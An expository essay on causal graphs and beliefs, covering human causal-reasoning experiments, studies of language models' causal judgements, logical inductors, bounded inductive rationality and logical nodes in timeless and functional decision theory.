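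**Association.** People may expect causally linked variables to occur together, which Rehder and Waldmann call a "rich-get-richer" bias. This explains why people judge one cause more likely when another is present. It can't by itself account for the explaining away that people do, since that requires one cause to make another less likely.

Ambuehl and colleagues know of no account that most researchers accept as explaining all the results. The three accounts could also all be true, either of different people or of the same person on different questions.

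### What people expect when they act

The best evidence that people's beliefs are causal comes from questions about actions. In 2009, York Hagmayer and Sloman compared two graphs over the same three variables. In a chain, an action caused a second variable, which caused a third. In a fork, the second variable caused both the action and the third variable. These graphs imply the same independences, and participants who only observed the action drew the same conclusions about the second variable from both. When someone chose the action or was forced into it, participants thought the second variable more likely in the chain than in the fork. Deleting the arrows into the action gives the same result, so their answers passed the third test, at least in the direction of the difference.

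However, causal thinking can make beliefs incoherent. In 1980, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. Most people chose the first. But if blue eyes are equally common among mothers and daughters, the two probabilities are equal, because each is the chance that both have blue eyes divided by the frequency of blue eyes in either group. No joint distribution with equal frequencies can match the popular answer.

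In 2025, Sandro Ambuehl and Rui Huang put people in the dieter's position and tested whether they behaved as Spiegler's model predicts. Someone who reads the data through a single graph can believe that the act works only if that graph is the chain from act to symptom to outcome, and must then also believe that the act makes no difference once the symptom is held fixed. The participants' beliefs violated this requirement, as well as weaker requirements for people who are unsure which graph is right and mix several. When the experimenters changed the setting, behaviour moved in the direction the model predicts, but much less than predicted.

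Misread frequencies could account for part of this. In the same data, many participants perceived causal effects only a quarter as large as the real ones, whereas Spiegler's agent estimates its probabilities without error. But shrinking every effect would not make people expect the act to matter once the symptom is fixed, because the real effect is then zero. Spiegler's theory seems to describe the kind of mistake people make better than it describes any one person's beliefs.

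### Giving language models the same questions

In February 2025, Dettki and colleagues reported giving Rehder and Waldmann's questions to four language models at the minimum randomness setting. They measured how closely each model's answers followed the ranking of people's answers. They also fitted collider networks, treating the probabilities of the causes and the strengths of the arrows as unknown. The table shows the fit of a version with four free parameters.

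| | Correlation with people | Are the causes independent? | Explaining away | Correlation with fitted network | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | Closest to independent | Stronger than people | 0.89 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | One makes the other slightly less likely | Strongest | 0.88 | 12.0 |
| People | – | One makes the other more likely | Weak | 0.78 | 11.5 |
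| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | Larger violation than people | None | 0.73 | 19.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | Larger violation than people | None | 0.67 | 23.4 |

The two better models did not simply reproduce human mistakes, even though they had learned from human writing. GPT-4o also treated the causal links as nearly certain. With the average fitted settings for GPT-4o, the effect has about a 1% chance when both causes are absent, compared with 23% for people. Part of the gap may be due to the response slider, which started at 50 and may have kept people's answers near the middle.

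The models tested in earlier studies are now old. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (February 2026), Dettki, Wu and Rehder tested more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most treated the causes as independent. They also explained away more strongly than people do, meaning that when an effect had occurred, learning that one cause was present lowered their estimate of the other cause by more. A minority violated independence as people do.

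To check whether the models relied on what they already knew about economics or the weather, the researchers replaced the variable names with random strings. In another condition they added irrelevant sentences. These sentences weakened explaining away in many models and made their answers fit a network less well, especially when the names were meaningless. Asking the models to reason step by step largely restored explaining away and improved the fit.

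The researchers also fitted a network to the answers to ten of the eleven questions and used it to predict answers to the remaining one. Several language models were at least as predictable as people, particularly when they reasoned step by step. Predicting the remaining answer accurately is better evidence for a single underlying network than fitting all eleven well, because a network with four adjustable numbers can fit even quite inconsistent answers.

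The fitted networks in this second study use a formula called noisy-OR, in which each cause has its own chance of producing the effect:

P(effect | causes) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m1 if cause 1 is present) × (1 − m2 if cause 2 is present)

m1 and m2 are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. Most models had higher strengths relative to b than people did. The two Gemini 2.5 models had strengths close to 1 and b close to 0, which means that the stated causes almost always produce the effect and almost nothing else does.

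With those values, strong explaining away is unavoidable. If the effect occurred and one cause was absent, the other must have been present, but if one cause was present, the other keeps its original probability. When each cause is present half the time, these two probabilities for the other cause differ by 50 percentage points, compared with 24 when the strengths are 0.7 and b is 0.2. So a model that explains away more than people do may just be taking the story more literally, not reasoning better. Dettki and colleagues warn that this could be a weakness where unmentioned causes matter.

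Most of the models in the 2026 study roughly pass the second test for the graph in the prompt. This shows that they can use a graph they are given, but not that they have one of their own. The results tell us nothing about the third test, because none of the eleven questions is about an intervention. They also tell us nothing about the fourth, because a network that fits a model's answers needn't correspond to anything in the model's internal activity.

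Even the first test remains partly open. The joint distribution of three yes-or-no variables has only seven free numbers, so answers to eleven questions can easily contradict one another. When a fitted network misses by 10 points, the model's answers may reflect a different graph or fit no joint distribution at all. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested coherence more directly. They repeatedly asked language models for probabilities and checked whether the answers satisfied identities that hold for all coherent probabilities. For example, the probability of rain must equal the probability of rain with wind plus that of rain without wind. According to Dettki and colleagues' description of that work, the models' judgements systematically violated such identities. When stated probabilities violate them, no network can match those probabilities exactly, however many arrows it has.

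## What structure the beliefs of a logical inductor have

Language models' stated probabilities can violate basic identities of probability, and nobody has proved that this will stop. A logical inductor's probabilities violate them too, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove many theorems about how those probabilities improve. This makes logical inductors a good place to look for the structure that a very capable bounded reasoner's beliefs would have. They are not realistic, however, because the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues give is far too slow to use.

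### Sentences as shares

Each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the inductor sets a price for each share, and we read the price as the probability that the sentence is true. A price of 10 cents for "the digit of pi at position 10^100 is a 7" means a probability of 10%.

A separate program, the deductive process, publishes sentences as it proves them. On day n it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The inductor has to set prices for sentences the process has not yet proved.

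Traders are programs that take all the prices so far as input and output how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The time a trader takes to compute its strategy for day n can grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The inductor has to trade with all of them at its own prices.

On any given day, many sentences have been neither proved nor disproved, so a trader's shares have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published by that day and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

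Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 20, the trader has risked less than $10, and from then on it makes 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, it pays $5. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10, even if the axioms prove neither A nor B.

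### How the algorithm finds prices

The algorithm has to set prices that no efficient trader can exploit, without knowing in advance which traders are clever. Each day it takes four steps:

1. It takes the first n traders from a fixed list of all efficiently computable traders. (The list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and ignores any program that runs over its limit.)
2. It makes a copy of each trader for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down the copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget.
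3. It adds up all these orders, giving the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). All the copies together can lose at most $2, so if any single trader could exploit the market, this combined trader could too.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders for day n would make at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The combined trader's total profit is then less than $1 (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...), so it can't exploit the market. Therefore no trader on the list can either.

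Orders depend on prices, so without some restriction on orders, the prices in the last step might not exist. For example, a share in the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such traders by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

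To set prices for many sentences at once, "Logical Induction" uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem. It defines an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. The theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader does nothing, except perhaps buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither trade can make a profit. The algorithm tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one close enough to such prices.

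### What the theorems guarantee

Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, the price of each sentence must converge to a limit, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The same method shows that the limiting prices are coherent. Theorems have a limiting price of $1, and refutable sentences have a limiting price of $0. If two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices.

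Logical inductors can learn to assign high probability to theorems before they are proved. A reasoner that gave each sentence probability 0 until it saw a proof, and 1 afterwards, would also be right about every theorem eventually, but only once it had the proof. If an efficient program lists a series of theorems, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if the proof won't appear for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

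The theorem about digits that look random concerns the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute the digits in time. If no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence where 7s are unusually common or rare, then the price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" on day n tends to 10 cents. If the price fell below 9 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and make an average of at least 1 cent per share. The deductive process eventually settles each digit, and the price of that sentence goes to $0 or $1.

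Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to bring a theorem's price within a given distance of $1 and keep it there. Such a function would let us decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible in general.

### When there is a joint distribution

A Bayesian network can represent an agent's beliefs only if they fit a joint probability distribution, and a logical inductor's beliefs on a given day may not. Its probabilities are prices, and in an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the price on day 17 is 12 cents for "A and B" but 1 cent for B. The ratio of these prices would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 100%, but the prices themselves remain incoherent, and no Bayesian network can reproduce them, however many arrows it has.

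The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. If every price on day 23 were changed to zero, a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day.

Over time, the prices get close to a joint distribution, at least for small groups of sentences that follow a simple pattern. Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no statements about the nth run of some program. Exactly one of the eight combinations of their truth values is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these combinations on day n add up to nearly $1 for large n. A more general result of theirs implies that the price of A is close to the total price of the four combinations in which A is true. Some joint distribution is therefore close to the prices of all these sentences.

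The argument doesn't extend to a group of sentences that keeps growing. There are 2^n combinations of n sentences, and small errors in their prices could add up to a large one. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar reason for not calculating a sentence's probability from its conditional probabilities given every possible history.

In the limit, the prices are fully coherent, so a network can represent them, as it can any coherent beliefs. Every sentence that the axioms settle has a limiting probability of zero or one, and something known for certain is independent of everything else. The sparsest network over these sentences therefore has no arrows, a consequence the paper doesn't discuss. Dependences among these sentences exist only while the inductor is still uncertain about them.

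### Where a sparse graph could come from

No one seems to have published a proof, or even a conjecture, that logical inductors learn causal structure. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems do not involve causal graphs or interventions, so any conclusion about causal structure has to be inferred.

Individual prices carry little information about how beliefs depend on each other. In one of the paper's examples, sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and every sentence in a cluster makes the same claim about one unpredictable digit. The inductor learns to price each sentence at about 50 cents, just as it would if each sentence were about a different digit. Only the prices of compound sentences differ between the two cases.

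Traders can't enforce independence the way they enforce the rules of logic, because prices that violate it don't necessarily offer a guaranteed profit. Take the two seeds that may germinate in the cold, with prices of 50 cents for each seed sprouting and 41 cents for both. A trader that treats the seeds as independent will value the share in both at 25 cents and sell it at 41. If both seeds sprout, it loses 59 cents. Hedging with other shares can't guarantee a profit either. The prices come from a joint probability distribution, so every portfolio breaks even on average under that distribution, and a portfolio that gains in one outcome must lose in another.

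If exactly one of three outcomes will occur and their prices add up to 90 cents, logic guarantees a 10-cent profit to anyone who buys one share of each. A trader who bets on independence, by contrast, profits only if the facts turn out favorably over many repetitions.

A sparse graph should therefore appear when something with a sparse structure generates the facts. Suppose a program simulates the garden with the timer, using remote digits of pi wherever the garden involves chance. Whether it rains on the nth simulated day is then a mathematical fact. There are sixteen combinations of rain, sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement, each with a frequency given by the garden's causal graph. For example, rain without the sprinkler on a wet, slippery pavement has a frequency of

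0.25 × 6/7 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.145

If each combination looks random to every efficient trader, the theorem about digits applies, and the price of each combination on day n tends to that combination's frequency. The sixteen prices then approximately satisfy all the independences in the causal graph.

In this example, a sparse network approximately fits the inductor's beliefs, but the inductor may not be biased toward sparse networks. If the simulated garden had contained every possible dependence, the prices would have matched that too. The backward network, in which wetness comes before rain, fits the same sixteen numbers, so we can't infer from the prices that rain causes wetness.

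A trader might also have a causal graph built into it. The simulated pavement is wet on 32% of days, so if the market charged 25 cents for "the pavement is wet", this trader would buy and make about 7 cents a share on average. But a trader that had only counted wet days would do the same. Once the price reached 32 cents, neither would make money on average, and an observer couldn't tell from the price which trader had corrected it.

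### Observations from the outside world

Logical inductors can also form beliefs about matters that the axioms leave open. Suppose we add symbols to the language for "it rains on day 1", "it rains on day 2", and so on, without any axioms about them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some positive constant C, the inductor's limiting probability for any finite record of rainy and dry days is more than C times what a universal semimeasure gives it. A universal semimeasure is, roughly, a weighted mixture of all computable ways to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, with larger weights for simpler ways.

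Suppose a causal graph with computable tables generates the weather, the semimeasure gives that process a weight of 2^(−100), and C is 2^(−50). The inductor's limiting beliefs then give every record at least 2^(−150) times its true probability. This is a weak guarantee for a record of ten days, but the factor is the same for ten million days. The average disadvantage per day therefore becomes negligible as the record grows, and most of the inductor's predictions must end up close to those of the true process.

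If that process has a sparse graph, the inductor's predictions will approximate those of the process, but the graph of its full set of beliefs won't be sparse. The inductor gives positive probability to the claim that it will rain every day forever, and also to the claim that it will never rain. If it treated the days as independent, with a fixed chance of rain strictly between zero and one, both claims would have probability zero. Rain on one day is therefore evidence about every other day, as one sprouting seed was evidence about the next. Adding a variable for which process is right could make the graph sparse again, but this variable would need a value for every computable process.

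The theorems also offer little support for the argument that a causal graph should be preferred because it is shorter to describe. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the axioms do not refute a sentence, its limiting probability is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is another positive constant and κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out the sentence. This keeps the inductor from giving simple hypotheses too little probability, but it is only a minimum, so the inductor can still give a complicated hypothesis more probability than a simple one. The causal graph for the garden with the timer is about 6.6 bits shorter to describe than the backward network, and a logical inductor can ignore a difference of that size.

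### Data, proofs, experts and constraints

If a causal graph isn't a good general description of a logical inductor's beliefs, they might instead imitate the process that generates the data. This description works well for weather and simulated gardens, but less well for pure mathematics. A short deterministic program generates the digits of pi, yet the inductor's probabilities for remote digits look like those for rolls of a ten-sided die. To imitate the program, a network would need a variable for every intermediate state of the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to Markov logic networks, which have a variable for each instance of a logical formula. They argue that answering questions with such a network would be little easier than running the program.

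There is little reason to think that proofs give a logical inductor's beliefs their structure, although they lead from axioms to theorems in a fixed direction, much as a causal graph leads from causes to effects. The order of the proofs affects when prices change, but the inductor never sees how the deductive process reached a result. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as receiving a stream of statements like "#92305 or #19666 is true". Its prices are also often accurate before the proofs arrive, and evidence travels in both directions. A sentence becomes more probable if something probable turns out to imply it, and less probable if it turns out to imply something improbable.

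The algorithm contains a market of experts, which helps to explain why its prices are incoherent at first. Each trader has a limited budget and may exploit only one small pattern. In many forecasting methods that combine experts, every expert predicts the data, but here a trader can profit from a price difference between a sentence and its double negation without predicting whether the sentence is true. However, the market describes how the algorithm reaches its beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves. Two inductors with different lists of traders will converge to the same price for every sentence that the axioms prove or disprove.

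While a logical inductor is still uncertain, its beliefs seem best described as a set of constraints on the prices it assigns to sentences. Suppose a program produces groups of seven sentences, and exactly three in each group are true, but it is hard to tell which. The inductor learns to make the seven prices in each group add up to about $3. Or suppose a main program outputs zero whenever a helper program reports an error. The inductor learns to price "the main program outputs zero" at least as high as "the helper reports an error". Garrabrant and colleagues describe each day's prices as the outcome of many such constraints, all learned from experience.

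Constraints like these are local, since each can mention just a few sentences, but they have no arrows. "Exactly three of these seven are true" treats all seven alike. As with the twenty lamps, a Bayesian network over the seven would make the last depend on all six others. The constraint also requires only that the seven prices add up to $3, which three prices of $1 and four of zero would satisfy. If nothing distinguishes the sentences, each should cost about 43 cents, but that figure comes from how often such sentences are true. The beliefs therefore seem to combine logical constraints with learned frequencies, and they resemble a causal graph only if the frequencies do.

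The algorithm's internal computation resembles a causal graph even less. It searches for all the day's prices together, without passing information along arrows from one variable to the next. Garrabrant and colleagues say the right comparison is with Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which mixes all computable hypotheses, rather than with belief propagation, an efficient method of calculating with Bayesian networks. One of the simulated traders might use a causal graph, but the criterion doesn't require the whole algorithm to use one.

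### Conditioning and intervening

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning all the prices of a logical inductor on a fixed sentence B gives another logical inductor, for the theory with B as an extra axiom. The result also holds when the list of extra sentences grows by one each day. We could therefore start with an inductor for a theory with no arithmetic axioms, condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and get an inductor for arithmetic.

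This is a strong result about learning that B is true, but it doesn't cover the effects of making B true. In the garden with the rain sensor, an inductor that has learned the frequencies of ordinary days assigns wet pavement a probability of 68% given that the sprinkler is on, but the correct probability for someone who switches the sprinkler on is 80%.

The inductor could learn the second number if its language had a sentence for "the gardener overrides the sensor", and if the gardener did this often enough without regard to the weather. But it would learn that number as just one more frequency. A causal graph of the garden with the timer predicts the results of all 80 interventions from eight numbers. The theorems don't require the probabilities an inductor assigns to the results of an untried intervention to agree with those it assigns for other interventions, so even if its expectations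 follow a graph where it has seen the results, they may not elsewhere.

The theorem about conditioning on a statement B guarantees nothing if the axioms refute B. In that case no assignment of truth values is consistent with the axioms plus B, so from some day on there is no way to value a trader's shares, and any prices count as unexploitable. This matters for logical counterfactuals, which often start from a refutable statement.

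### Actions that are rarely taken

The problem is worst when the inductor's prices determine which actions anyone tries. Suppose a watering system consults a logical inductor every evening to choose between a hose and a watering can. It picks whichever has the higher conditional price for "the tomatoes survive the week". The tomatoes would survive 90% of the time with the hose and 60% with the can. The inductor's price is right for the can but only 10% for the hose, so the system always uses the can.

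A trader who knows better will want to bet that the tomatoes survive if the system uses the hose. Suppose the price of "the system uses the hose" is 1 cent, and the price of "it uses the hose and the tomatoes survive" is 0.1 cents. The trader buys one share of the second sentence and sells a tenth of a share of the first, at no net cost. If the system uses the hose, the trader gains 90 cents if the tomatoes survive and loses 10 cents if they die, for an average profit of 80 cents. If the system uses the can, both sentences are false and the trader breaks even.

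The system uses the can every evening, so the trader never makes any money. A price of 10% for the hose can therefore last forever without anyone exploiting the market. A trader who wrongly insists that the hose kills tomatoes also loses nothing. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Scott Garrabrant, 2017) discusses this difficulty, which arises because an agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take. Which trader's opinion sets the price can then depend on the arbitrary order in which the algorithm lists its traders.

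The arithmetic of small numbers leads to the same conclusion. As the inductor learns that the system never uses the hose, the price of "the system uses the hose" tends to zero, and so does the price of any conjunction that includes it. If these prices are 0.1 cents and 0.09 cents, the conditional probability is 90%. If the second price is 0.01 cents instead, the conditional probability is 10%. The two markets differ by less than a tenth of a cent, so a theorem that pricing errors tend to zero is compatible with both.

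The system could experiment by sometimes choosing at random, but it has to keep doing so. If it tries the hose with probability 1/n on day n, it will try it about 14 times in the first million days and will never stop. If the price stayed wrong, a trader could make an unlimited profit, so the price should eventually be right. But with probability 1/n², the expected number of trials over all time is less than two, so the price could easily stay wrong.

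The trials must also be unrelated to anything else that affects the tomatoes. If the system used the hose only in droughts, the traders would have plenty of evidence, but the conditional price would reflect the effects of both the drought and the hose.

### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes a different approach and makes testing part of its definition of rationality. Its agent faces a series of decisions. In each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then sees the actual reward for that option. The agent doesn't need to assign probabilities to sentences.

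The theory evaluates the agent against hypotheses, each of which specifies an option and predicts the reward for choosing it. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If an efficiently computable hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by choosing the options it specifies. The agent may reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions.

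Suppose the watering system were such an agent, with a reward of 1 when the tomatoes survive. It expects 0.6 from using the can, and one hypothesis is that using the hose would get 0.9. The system has to test this hypothesis by using the hose, whereas a trader in the logical inductor's market could only wait for the system to use it. The rewards from the hose match the hypothesis, so the system can't reject it and has to raise its own expectations, which it can justify only by getting better rewards.

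Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents of this kind learn to value a lottery at its expected reward, even if it only looks random because its outcome is hard to compute, as with a bet on a remote digit of pi. So, like a logical inductor, these agents can treat unpredictable mathematical facts as if they were random.

However, this agent has even less need of a causal graph. It might have no joint distribution over rain, wetness and sprinklers, and no view about what would happen if someone else covered the pavement. It needs only an estimate of its own reward and a record of how well each hypothesis has done. This approach fixes the problem of untested prices for repeated choices, as long as the agent can recover from being wrong in some of the tests. A gardener can risk losing a few tomato plants this way, but she can't safely find out whether a mushroom is poisonous by eating it.

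## Putting mathematical facts into the graph

An unfinished calculation can affect what a reasoner should expect to see in the physical world. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a causal graph can't represent these expectations if all its variables are physical events, and he proposes adding variables for mathematical facts.

### Two calculators

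Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are each about to display the same far-off digit of pi. (Yudkowsky's calculators multiply 123 by 456, but a single digit keeps the probabilities simple.) The gardener has inspected every transistor in both machines. She knows that both work and that both will compute this digit, but she can't do the calculation herself. She should give a probability of 0.1 to a 7 on Mars, 0.1 to a 7 on Venus, and about 0.1 to a 7 on both, since the displays will match.

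In a graph of physical events, each display's only parent is its calculator's initial state. The Markov condition then makes the displays independent for someone who knows both initial states, so the probability of two 7s should be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

A gardener who accepted this would be easy to exploit. If the displays were independent, there would be a 19% chance of a 7 on at least one of them, so she would pay 18p for a ticket that pays £1 in that case. She would also sell, for 2p, a ticket that pays £1 if both displays show a 7. Both tickets pay £1 if the digit is a 7 and nothing if it isn't, so she loses 16p either way. She loses money because her prices treat the displays as independent. A trader couldn't make a guaranteed profit from a logical inductor whose prices violated independence.

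Two sealed envelopes containing the same number would also be correlated, but not for someone who saw the number before the envelopes left Earth. Knowing the calculators' complete physical starting state would not remove their correlation for the gardener, who would still have to do the sum. A coherent reasoner would not have this problem, because it would already know the digit.

The gardener could draw an arrow from the display on Mars to the display on Venus. This network would fit her probabilities, but it would be wrong about interventions. If an astronaut sticks a paper 7 over the display on Mars, nothing changes on Venus.

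Yudkowsky adds a logical node, a variable that stands for the output of a computation or the truth of a mathematical statement. Here the node is the digit, which has ten possible values, each with probability 0.1. An arrow runs from it to each display. The displays are independent given the digit, so the probability of two 7s is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The graph also gives the right answer for the paper 7, because sticking it on removes only the arrow into the Mars display.

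Logical nodes work for unreliable calculators too. Suppose three calculators each show the right digit 99% of the time and otherwise a random wrong one. If two show a 7 and one shows a 1, the odds that the digit is a 7 rather than a 1 are 891 to 1. We infer the digit from the displays, just as we infer a disease from its symptoms. Yudkowsky claims only that uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, not that numbers physically affect the world.

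### A conjecture and two proofs

Similar patterns occur within mathematics. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture a 50% chance of being true, and two colleagues who have never met each send her a purported proof. If the conjecture is false, both proofs contain mistakes. If it's true, she thinks each proof is valid with probability 0.6, independently of the other. So each proof is valid with probability 0.3, and both are valid with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, twice the 0.09 that independence would imply.

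If she finds that the first proof is valid, her probability for the second rises from 0.3 to 0.6, because she now knows that the conjecture is true. If she had already known this from some third proof, checking the first would have told her nothing about the second. And if she had found a counterexample, she would have known that both proofs were wrong. (Proofs that rely on the same unchecked lemma would stay dependent, and she would need another node for the lemma.)

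A fork, with arrows from the conjecture to the two proofs, has these independences. Reversing the arrows, on the grounds that proofs establish conjectures, would create a collider, in which the proofs are independent until she learns whether the conjecture is true.

A chain from the first proof to the conjecture to the second proof fits her probabilities as well as the fork does. To choose between them, she can imagine someone slipping an error into the first manuscript. That manuscript would no longer contain a valid proof, but the conjecture would be just as likely to be true, and the second proof just as likely to be valid. This fits the fork but not the chain. She can test the reversed chain by imagining the same change to the second manuscript. She can't test the conjecture this way, because no one can change whether it is true.

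### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in it if she expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take box B alone or both boxes. The predictor has already left. She is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

Under causal decision theory, the agent intervenes on the act. The probability p that box B is full is then the same whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.

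Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats the choice as the output of a computation. The agent draws a graph that includes logical nodes for the unknown outputs of computations, takes into account what it knows about the initial state of its own computation, and then intervenes on the node for that computation's output. Functional decision theory is a later theory built on the same idea. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a good predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, so the prediction and the act are like the displays of two calculators working on the same sum. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the value of an act a as

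U(a) = the sum over states s of P(s | do(output = a)) × u(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as box B being full, and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in that state. Setting the output to "one box" changes both the act and the prediction, so box B is full with probability 0.99. If the output is "two boxes", that probability is 0.01.

| Intervention | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
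| On the act | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| On the logical node | $990,000 | $11,000 |

If the agent intervenes on the logical node, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for taking one box to be better.

An agent that conditions on its act also gets $990,000 and $11,000, without a graph. But the two approaches give different answers for Cheryl, whose potassium deficiency tends to cause her both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. Her potassium level doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure, so if she intervenes on that output, she should eat the banana, as she should under causal decision theory.

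Newcomb's problem alone doesn't require a logical node. *Decision theory*, a 2009 post on the forum Less Wrong, points out that the agent could intervene on the physical state of its own brain. If the predictor scanned that brain, the brain's state is an ordinary cause of both the prediction and the act, so the agent should again take one box.

The two methods differ when an agent meets a copy of itself that has never scanned it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. An agent that intervenes on its own brain expects its choice not to affect the other player's, so it calculates that defecting will gain it $1, and defects. An agent that intervenes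 on the output of the program they share compares $2 for mutual cooperation with $1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

In another example from Levinstein and Soares, intervening on the act looks worse. Death has predicted whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will kill her if they are in the same city. She values survival at $1,000. For $1, she can buy a random coin that Death can't predict and let it choose the city. The coin gives her an even chance of living, whereas she is certain to die if she chooses for herself. If she intervenes on the logical node, the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and choosing either city herself is worth nothing. If she intervenes on the act, Death's location stays fixed. At least one city then seems to offer at least an even chance of survival, worth $500 or more, so she should refuse the coin. Levinstein and Soares don't rule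 out that some other version of causal decision theory would recommend buying it.

Defenders of causal decision theory don't accept that the agents who end up richer must have chosen rationally. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, although most people who do so find box B empty. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she rewards a choice, however the agent arrives at it, and that any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, academic decision theorists do not take functional decision theory very seriously.

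### Which computations count as the same

Two exact copies of a program can easily share a single node. Two working calculators of different designs can also share one, because they give the same answer to every sum. A predictor can even share a node with the program it predicts if it reaches the same answer by a shortcut. According to a well-known story, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss used a shortcut to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and got 5,050, the same result as adding them one at a time.

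It is less clear what to do about a predictor that only approximates the agent. Levinstein and Soares say that functional decision theory needs an account of when two distinct algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, and that no full account exists. A commenter on *Decision theory* raises a more basic problem. We may never know whether two programs always give the same results, and the commenter thinks this makes the question effectively meaningless. They would rather compare the physical processes directly, just as we can see that two plants are alike without supposing that both are instances of some ideal plant.

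A bounded reasoner might only need a probability that the two programs agree. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor ran an exact copy of it, and a 99% chance that she tossed a fair coin. If the agent evaluates its choices by intervening on the logical node, taking one box has an expected value of $505,000 and taking both has an expected value of $496,000.

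However, the agent can't work out which graph is right from how often the predictor is right. Another commenter imagines a predictor who checks the colour of a dot on each person's forehead. A red dot has always gone with a mental defect that makes people answer "one box" to every question. This predictor could have the same record as one who models people's reasoning, but her prediction doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. The graph should therefore have no arrow from that output to the prediction, and the agent should take both boxes. Taking one box is better by $979,000 in the graph with the arrow and worse by $1,000 in the graph without it.

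The problem gets harder with large groups. Arbital applies the same idea to elections. A voter should compare the costs and benefits if everyone who reasons similarly votes with those if they all stay home. If ten people reason similarly enough, voting may be a waste of time, but if a hundred thousand do, they could decide the election. Her choice could therefore depend on how similar another person's reasoning must be to count, which the theory doesn't specify.

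### Arrows between theorems

Mathematical facts also bear on one another. In the early 1980s, mathematicians knew of both Fermat's Last Theorem and the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, a claim about elliptic curves, but saw no connection between them. Gerhard Frey then suggested that the conjecture implied the theorem, and Ken Ribet proved this implication. After that, a mathematician's probability for the theorem had to be at least as high as her probability for the conjecture.

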